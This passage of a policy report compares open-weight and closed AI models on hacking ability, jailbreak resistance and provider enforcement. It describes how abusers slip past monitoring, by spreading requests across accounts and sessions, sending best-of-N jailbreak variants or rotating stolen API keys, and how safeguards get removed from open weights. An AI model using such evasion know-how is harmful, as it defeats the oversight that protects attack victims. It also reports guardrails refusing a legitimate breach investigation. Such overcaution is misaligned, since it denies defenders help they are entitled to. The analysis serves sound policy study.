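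Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in the result, but others also found a large improvement. In an assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. The security company Irregular ran the model through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

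Scores on the same benchmark can differ widely because testers count different things. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3 was 12%. CAISI gives credit for each of 16 milestones on the way to an exploit, such as crashing the program or writing to its memory. Z.ai probably did something similar, while Anthropic's figure covers only finished exploits. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% on milestones but did not achieve full code execution for any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models in the same assessment achieved it for about 20 flaws, or roughly half. That is far above the 14% of attempts that Anthropic recorded for Mythos Preview, so even counts of finished exploits depend on the set-up and on which closed models the testers choose.

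Models' memory of public code also complicates the results. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this inflates scores for both kinds of model and does not obviously distort the comparison between them. But such tests may overstate how well either kind would do on code it has never seen.

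### Capability and harm

These tests measure what a model can do when a competent tester directs it against a target, not how many people attempt attacks, whom they attack or how often they succeed. The targets are also easier than real ones. "The Last Ones" was built with a way in, and it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable version of V8 along with the patch that fixes the flaw, so a finished exploit would work only against people who had not updated their browsers.

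The tests also compare models with each other, not people who have a model with people who do not. They can show that GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not how much it adds to what people can already do. It may add little for a professional group that already has exploits, or for a novice who does not know how to use one.

There is little evidence so far from outside the laboratory. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports the AI commentator Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but five or six weeks is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an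 attacker ran on a private machine.

### Were closed models' safeguards tested as hard?

Closed models usually have two layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and the provider adds separate programs that check inputs and outputs. CAISI turned those programs off for its capability tests to find out the most the models could do, but the public cannot turn them off. The lag of four to seven months was therefore measured with most of the models' protection turned off. For an abuser whom a closed service turns away, the best model available may well be an open-weight one, in which case the lag is irrelevant.

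CAISI tested safeguards separately, using the closed models as they are deployed to the public. It gave each model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unmodified and then with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most requests in both conditions, and the most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. Those tasks have no openly malicious purpose, and defenders do the same work, so a model trained to recognise bad intentions has few signs of them to detect. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

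Such results are the least an abuser can achieve with an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the weights can also remove the model's refusals, as CAISI notes. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

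That is good evidence that Claude's safeguards stop simple attacks better, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would look for a technique that works on Claude instead of reusing one that works on GLM-5.3. CAISI's published jailbreaks have a similar weakness, because a closed provider can read them too and update its filters. CAISI did use an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model, but only to test agent hijacking, where somebody hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. Hijacking mainly endangers a model's users, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model resists users who are themselves the abusers.

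These studies did not put closed models through as hard a test as open-weight ones. For open weights, the testers could assume the worst case, in which the safeguards are gone. An equivalent test of a closed service would have a skilled team spend weeks trying to get harmful work done through ordinary accounts, replacing any that the provider bans and using any fine-tuning service on offer. None of the studies attempted this, and none tested whether the provider would notice the abuse and act on it, which is the main advantage people claim for closed release.

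Counting refusals of harmful requests also doesn't show how often a model refuses legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on CAISI's malicious requests but be useless to a defender. Axios reported that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for its investigation because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests for help.

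### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can test the worst case before publishing weights by altering the model as an abuser might. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss and described the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). The company's researchers trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biological threats and hacking, and compared them with the best closed and open-weight models they could test.

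The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in the company's safety framework in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not substantially so. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

This test is more demanding than asking whether the model refuses harmful requests, since it does not rely on safeguards users can remove. But its comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because a weaker model without supervision may be more useful to an abuser than a stronger one that a provider can monitor. The judgment that o3 was below the High level is the better argument because it does not depend on supervision, but OpenAI both set that level and decided which models reached it.

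The comparison also went out of date almost at once. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 was level overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released four months after its gpt-oss paper. By September, GLM-5.3 was building exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's results still describe gpt-oss, but "weaker than o3" is no longer a useful standard for a new release, and "no better than existing open-weight models" is much easier to meet now that those models include GLM-5.3.

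The public tests of GLM-5.2 did not include this kind of retraining. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate their ability. The lag might therefore be shorter than AISI measured for a well-funded group that adapted GLM-5.2 to hacking.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Trained refusals are easy to remove because the underlying knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep biology relevant to weapons out of the model by filtering its training text. They tested for this knowledge with exam questions whose answers are harmless in themselves.

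O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Their filter first searches every document for words on a list. About 91.6% of the documents in the main phase of training contained too few of these words to need a second check. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document that the word list had caught, or 8% to 9% of the total.

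The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored no better than guessing on one form of the biology test. Fine-tuning had broken earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, whereas the filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as an ordinary company might do, did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

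Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This weakness matters less if the abuser could have found and understood the passage alone, and more if the model can search for material and explain it to someone who could not. A closed provider could use the same weakness to offer a form of vetted access, by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and giving a database of that knowledge only to users it trusts.

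O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, on the theory that this would make it harder to teach them the correct facts later than if they had simply never learned them. The approach failed, and the models often did better on the test questions than models trained with filtering alone.

It is unclear how well the results apply to the models that cause most concern. GLM-5.3 is far larger than the models in these experiments, and a model of that size might work out from general science what the filter removed. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biology, because writing an exploit draws on the same knowledge of code as ordinary programming. Irregular's later finding that GLM-5.3 relies heavily on remembered open-source code supports this, since a developer could hardly remove that code and still sell a good coding model.

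Testing whether a model refuses requests cannot show whether its developer filtered the training data. CAISI scored GLM-5.2's biology answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that knew nothing about biology could have looked dangerous by giving detailed but wrong answers. Several large developers had said by August 2025 that they filter training data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed or how it evaluated the filtering.

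## What providers' enforcement records show

Laboratory tests don't show whether a provider would notice abuse on its own service and act on it. The best evidence is the provider's record of what it has caught. Anthropic has published totals of bans and appeals, detailed accounts of individual operations, and a study of banned hackers. When it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it also had to tell investors how much it had been earning from customers who broke its rules.

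### From a flagged request to a ban

Most enforcement begins with classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of prohibited use. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some hacking requests automatically, such as those for ransomware. Human investigators handle the more serious cases. They look for linked accounts, compare their findings with public reporting and information from other companies, and try to identify who is behind an operation. They then ban the accounts, warn authorities and victims where appropriate, and use what they learn to improve the classifiers.

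Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access if it suspects a violation, even without proof. Banned users can appeal. Some findings also lead to clearer rules. Investigators found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Several separate rules already prohibited this, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered them into one section.

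To find known images of child sexual abuse, software computes a short code, or hash, from each image a user uploads and compares it with the hashes of catalogued abuse images. Anthropic sends the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching (Anthropic, 2026). Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect uncatalogued abuse images, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking.

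Known images are about the easiest violation to detect, because the provider can check against a list. Hacking has no such list, and an attacker and a defender may send the same request. A provider can therefore be very good at detecting known images and poor at detecting hacking. Anthropic describes its image checks as running on its own services, but its rules also cover people who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers.

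### Eight times as many bans

Anthropic's totals for two consecutive half-years look like this, with the last two rows worked out from the first three:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

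The earlier figures come from the January edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026). Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Abuse may have increased, detection may have improved, or abusers may have started opening more accounts each. The service's very fast growth alone could also account for much of the rise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $8.1 billion a quarter, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, though revenue is a poor guide to the number of users.

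The ban total can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many abusers there are. It also doesn't show how many abusers were caught, because the 11.4 million are accounts, and one person can have many. Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The total also includes accounts that broke Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on which countries may use Claude, so it can include people doing ordinary office work from an unsupported country as well as ransomware gangs. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason.

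The appeal figures are also hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. If the 42,000 reversed bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic was wrong in 0.4% of cases. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, it banned 1.2 million users by mistake. The true figure is probably in between, because criminals with spare accounts have little reason to appeal, while some innocent users will have moved to another service instead.

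Appeals were about three times as likely to succeed as in the previous half-year. This could mean that the automated systems had become less accurate as Anthropic banned more accounts, or that its reviewers had become more lenient. Mistaken bans are unfair, and they also deny access to a closed model to people who are entitled to use it.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic estimates that customers who used its products "in violation of our usage policy or commercial terms" brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026. It booked this revenue "before restricting or terminating their access". Van Ess (2026) quotes the passage in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*.

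Van Ess estimated that the flagged customers paid at least $814 million. This was a minimum because the first version of the filing left out third-quarter revenue, which Anthropic supplied a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue for the nine months was $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The flagged customers' 5% to 7% share was therefore between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

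The revenue estimate is the most informative number in Anthropic's record because it gives more weight to accounts that used the models heavily. A ban total counts an account closed within a minute the same as one that ran for months. The estimate shows that Anthropic served some rule-breakers long enough, or on a large enough scale, to earn a great deal from them.

The estimate does not show what those customers were doing. The usage policy prohibits hacking, fraud and covert influence campaigns, but customers can also breach commercial terms in much more mundane ways. Illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, is plausibly a large contributor. It takes an enormous number of requests. The three Chinese companies, for example, exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*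 (2026) presents early evidence that new methods have cut the data such companies harvest by 90% to 99%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expanded its detection of violations in August and September and expects the revenue share to fall.

Revenue is a bad measure of harm. A company that resells Claude without permission may pay millions and harm only Anthropic, while someone planning a violent crime may pay nothing. Hackers who use stolen API keys charge their usage to their victims, so it may not appear in the revenue estimate. The estimate also excludes violations that Anthropic never found, and it may include legitimate work by customers who broke the rules only some of the time.

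Relatively few large customers probably brought in most of the money from violators. If violators' share of revenue was the same in the first half of the year as over the nine months, they paid between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion in that half-year, an average of $70 to $100 for each of the 11.4 million banned accounts. Many of those accounts are likely to have paid nothing, which would mean the others paid more.

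Those customers give the company a financial reason to enforce its rules slowly. Anthropic has warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth. Its operating loss from January to September was about $1.26 billion, less than even the low estimate of what the rule-breakers paid it. But serving them also cost money. Anthropic was so short of computing power in the third quarter that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. Banning a heavy user frees some of that capacity, so enforcement costs the company less than the revenue it gives up.

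### What Anthropic caught, and how late

Case studies sometimes show whether Anthropic stopped an operation before it did damage, which enforcement totals cannot. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical.

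In all five of the hacking operations that Anthropic describes at length, the attackers had stolen data before the company stopped them. A Russian-speaking espionage group ran one of these operations, targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took email from at least eight organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also used AI to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite the malware until they didn't.

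Another was a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets, got into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which the activist rotated so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

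These attacks can take far less than three weeks. In one case, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider that noticed after a day would have been too late to protect that company. Bans can still reduce the number of later victims, which may be all that after-the-fact enforcement can achieve against fast attackers. To protect the first victim, a provider has to block requests as they arrive.

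A ban also leaves attackers with whatever they have already made. A group in Hunan, China, including two undergraduates, set up Claude to search security products and network devices for unknown flaws. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity, but the group presumably still has its exploits.

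Some controls held. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. The attacker did steal production API keys from one AI company and used them to continue the attacks.

Anthropic has a better chance of catching influence campaigns early, because it may see the operators planning and writing before they publish anything. It rates the campaigns' reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. In one case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found no sign that the articles had spread beyond the agency's own network, rated the operation a two, and said it had intervened before the sites could build an audience.

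The small audience is not proof that the ban worked, because before the ban the agency had published thousands of articles that hardly anyone read, and later ones might have done no better. Anthropic itself observes that most of the influence content it found drew little or no real engagement.

The operation with a wide reach had an established outlet, a radio station that broadcast its pro-Russian material every day. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write the material, and Anthropic rated the operation a four. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic found the account after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which had noticed the operation first.

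Enforcement also varied in whether it came before or after an election. Russian state media used Claude to produce false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 vote. Judging by the period the case studies cover, Anthropic disrupted the operation in December at the earliest, after the vote. In Kenya, it caught a pro-government operator preparing fake grassroots posts for an election due in 2027.

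### A closer look at 832 banned hackers

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Most of the hackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. This is more encouraging for enforcement than the September cases, because if most hackers come to the provider while they are still preparing, it has a chance to stop them before there is a victim. Guru and colleagues do not report how often Anthropic did so.

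They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. An account could get up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are getting more out of AI, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

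The scores depend on Anthropic's judgment at several points, including Claude's grading of the users' technical skill. Leaving that grade out hardly changed the ranking, so it is unlikely to have distorted the results much. The choice of accounts is a bigger problem, because Guru and colleagues picked those with enough detail to identify the methods, which probably overrepresents people who used Claude heavily or hid their purpose badly.

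A Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used a similar number of methods. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let the model carry out long stretches of the attack on its own. A monitor that assessed each request separately, or counted suspicious methods, could easily have rated this group as unremarkable. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect that kind of automated activity.

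The study covers only a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. In the second half of 2025 alone, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, more than 1,700 for each one in the study. The ban totals and the detailed evidence about attackers therefore describe almost entirely different groups of users, so it would be a mistake to assume the 11.4 million are hackers like those in the study.

### What a provider cannot count

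A provider investigates itself, decides which cases to publish, and has no list of the abusers it missed. These limits can make its enforcement look worse or better than it is. Choosing the most striking operations probably makes enforcement look slower than it usually is, since an attack stopped on the first day rarely makes a good case study. On the other hand, the published cases include only abusers the provider eventually found.

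Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or on its Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may instead have preferred cheaper models that were good enough, or the abuse may have been harder to detect. The September cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Once an influence campaign's material leaves Anthropic's service, the company can't observe it directly and relies on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports. Anthropic also says little about whether banned users stay banned. EconoTimes reports that the company warned investors that some users may return through replacement accounts, and that revenue from them may reappear. That warning doesn't establish what share of banned users return.

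Providers could estimate how many abusers they miss by comparing two independent ways of finding them, much as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers flag 600 abusers and outside tips lead to 200, including 150 the classifiers had already flagged. The classifiers therefore caught 75% of the abusers found through tips. If they also caught 75% of all abusers, there are 800 in total (600 / 0.75). The two methods together found 650, so neither found the other 150.

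This estimate is accurate only if the two methods are independent. Someone careful enough to evade a classifier is probably less likely to attract a journalist's attention, so the true number of missed abusers is probably higher than the estimate. Even a rough estimate would still be more useful than another ban total. The provider would only need to record whether it had already flagged the account in each outside tip.

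Comparisons also need stable definitions. Anthropic reported 5,005 "pieces of content" to NCMEC for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 "reports" for the first half of 2026. One report can contain several pieces of content, so the increase can't be calculated from these figures. Comparing companies would be even harder. If another provider reported a tenth as many bans, it might have fewer abusers, weaker detection or narrower rules, or it might count people where Anthropic counts accounts. We therefore can't use Anthropic's record to judge how well OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI enforce their rules.

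Legal duties seem to produce some of the more useful disclosures. The revenue estimate appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, where a company must tell potential investors about its risks. Anthropic also publishes reports on moderation and complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, though these cover only certain features of its Claude.ai app. Neither the prospectus nor the reports were designed to measure how much misuse a provider catches. American regulators do not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and the third-quarter accounts in this one are unaudited.

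### No record at all for open weights

The developer of an open-weight model could not produce even these flawed records. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own hardware, Z.ai receives no requests and has no account to ban. It cannot tell the victim of an attack what the attacker asked the model for, or warn other companies about the attacker's servers. Companies that host the model could keep records of their own customers, but those records would leave out everyone who runs it privately.

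Counting known cases is therefore an unfair way to compare the two kinds of release. Anthropic could describe the Russian espionage group in such detail because the group used Claude. Had it used a downloaded model, the attacks might have been just as damaging, but investigators would have had to rely on evidence from the victims' side. Such evidence can still uncover some of what happened. For example, the group hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft published its own account of the technique in July 2026. But investigators who work this way can rarely name the model, so open-weight models may look safer than closed ones only because nobody can see the abuse.

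A record's value depends on what the provider does with it. Anthropic has used its findings to ban accounts, improve its classifiers and publish lists of addresses and domains that other defenders can block. If a banned group moves to an open-weight model, those lists remain useful for a while, but the provider can no longer see what the group does.

Weak enforcement at closed providers can also make open-weight models more dangerous. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) used distillation to copy hacking skills from leading American models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making this claim. If the allegation is true, closed providers failed to stop a violation of their terms, and some of the abilities they were guarding are now in a model that anyone can download.

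## Cases in which closed models were poorly monitored

Between them, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft are known to have failed at every step in stopping an abuser: seeing the use, recognising it as misuse, acting on it, and keeping the abuser out. Some of these failures came from accidents or poor judgment, but one large gap in monitoring was a feature that providers offered to business customers.

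### What a provider misses when it discards every exchange

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want to use AI models on material they have promised or are legally required to keep confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic offer them zero data retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs. The older form of this contract, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls Legacy ZDR, is available only on request and doesn't cover consumer plans.

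Automated filters still check each request as it passes through under zero data retention, and if they flag a session, Anthropic may keep its contents for up to two years. If they flag nothing, Anthropic does not keep the text, so it cannot compare it with what the same customer sends later.

Comparing conversations can reveal an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from a student or a system administrator, but together they suggest a break-in.

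A provider that discards each exchange can judge a customer only by one question at a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that a certain kind of question is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such question raises the odds that the customer is an attacker from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, far too little to justify a ban. If each further question doubles the odds again, fourteen questions in total bring them to 16,384 to 10,000, a probability of 62%. Real questions from one person are not independent, so reaching that probability would take more than fourteen.

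The attacker can also spread the fourteen questions over five accounts. Each account then sends about three, which brings the odds for that account to only 8 in 10,000. The provider therefore needs to keep the text and work out which accounts belong together. The problem is smaller within a single conversation, because a request to a chat model normally includes everything said so far, but an attacker can avoid this by starting a new one.

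Best-of-N jailbreaking, mentioned in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, raises a similar difficulty. An abuser sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get past the filter. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an abuser who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A provider that suspended the account after 20 refusals would cut that chance to 18%.

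A provider with zero data retention could still count refusals without storing any text. But the count would include only what the filter caught at the time, so it would miss requests that looked harmless. Investigators who later learned of a new method of misuse could not search old traffic for it.

Some evidence suggests that real attackers work across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026), discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, highlights attackers who take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic had seen such attacks in production and had caught several only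 by examining multiple requests together. This is the most direct evidence for storing data, but it comes from a company defending an unpopular rule and includes no exact count.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it later applied the same rule to their successors. The rule covered customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as direct customers. Ordinary consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The company had been preparing the change since at least March, when staff sent its leaders a report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to Anthropic's published Frontier Safety Roadmap.

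By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in cases such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In the August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it told business customers that they could keep zero data retention on its most advanced models.

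CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the data retention rule had kept many regulated firms, including banks, healthcare providers and legal firms, from adopting the models. Storing a bank's data with Anthropic meant that the bank had to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. The firms mostly accepted that somebody should review suspicious activity, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they objected to Anthropic doing it. Many operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't permit Anthropic's staff to see them.

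Anthropic gave way on data retention on 1 September, when it announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described retention on these models as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The public beta of the new system did not open until 23 November, so some customers used the company's strongest generally available models without this protection for almost twelve weeks.

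These customers were probably low-risk in one respect, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. But Anthropic had also justified the rule by citing thieves who use the credentials of legitimate businesses, and these customers were still exposed to such theft. The episode suggests that a provider's power to monitor depends partly on what its competitors require of customers, as well as on its control of the weights.

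### Alerts that go to the customer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the records of prompts and Claude's responses to the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team to collect. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

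OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two forms: the customer stores the text itself, or OpenAI stores it under keys that only the customer holds. The main difference from Anthropic's system is in what happens after an alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout in September. The four arrangements compare as follows:

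| Arrangement | Who stores unflagged text | Can monitoring connect separate conversations? | Who investigates an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older zero data retention | Nobody | No | The provider, using what its filters flagged |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer |
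| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer, while OpenAI can act on category and severity |

How well Anthropic's arrangement works depends on who the abuser is. If a thief has stolen a bank's API key, the bank may well be a better investigator than Anthropic. The bank wants the thief out, and its security staff can ask the employee whose key it is whether they made the requests, which Anthropic's investigators could not easily do. Requests made with a stolen key also look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security points out, so somebody who knows what the employee normally does has an advantage.

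Misuse by an employee is a harder case because the employer, who usually wants to stop it, may prefer to dismiss the person quietly and not tell Anthropic, the police or an outside victim. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore learns what the customer decides to tell it.

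If the customer is the abuser, the alert goes to the party with the strongest reason to ignore it and reveals that something has been flagged. Only eligible organisations can join, so protection against this depends on how carefully Anthropic vets them. Vetting matters more for software companies that build Claude into their own products. Such a company may have thousands of users whom Anthropic has never dealt with, and the company would be responsible for investigating all of them.

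Attacks on several customers at once may also be harder to detect. The activist described in Anthropic's September report rotated stolen API keys. If the keys come from ten companies, each company's storage holds about a tenth of the evidence. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but does not say whether its systems can combine signals from customers whose data is stored under separate keys. If they cannot, ten security teams may each receive a weak alert or no alert at all.

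The length of the rolling window matters for similar reasons. In the invented example, an attacker who asked one suspicious question every three days would leave ten in a 30-day window, which lowers the probability from 62% to about 9%. Anthropic has not disclosed the window's length, and Help Net Security notes that the company never argued that 30 days in particular was necessary. In a post quoted by The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that anomalous activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour". This suggests that Anthropic could detect much of what it is looking for with a shorter window, but would miss an attacker who spread suspicious questions over a longer period.

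Somebody also has to read the alerts. A large bank already has an around-the-clock security team, but a smaller firm may have nobody to spare. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If it works, it could make up for some of the human review the company has given up.

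OpenAI keeps more power to enforce its rules but has less evidence to act on. Its staff can see that an alert concerns a severe cyberattack, for example, but cannot check whether the customer was testing its own network. A customer that OpenAI has wrongly restricted can clear itself by sharing the relevant conversations, but it may have chosen zero data retention to keep those conversations private. Neither company has yet shown how many attacks its system catches. A good test would be to plant imitation attacks in the traffic of consenting customers, then count how many the monitor flags and how many the customers report.

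### Contractors with the filters off

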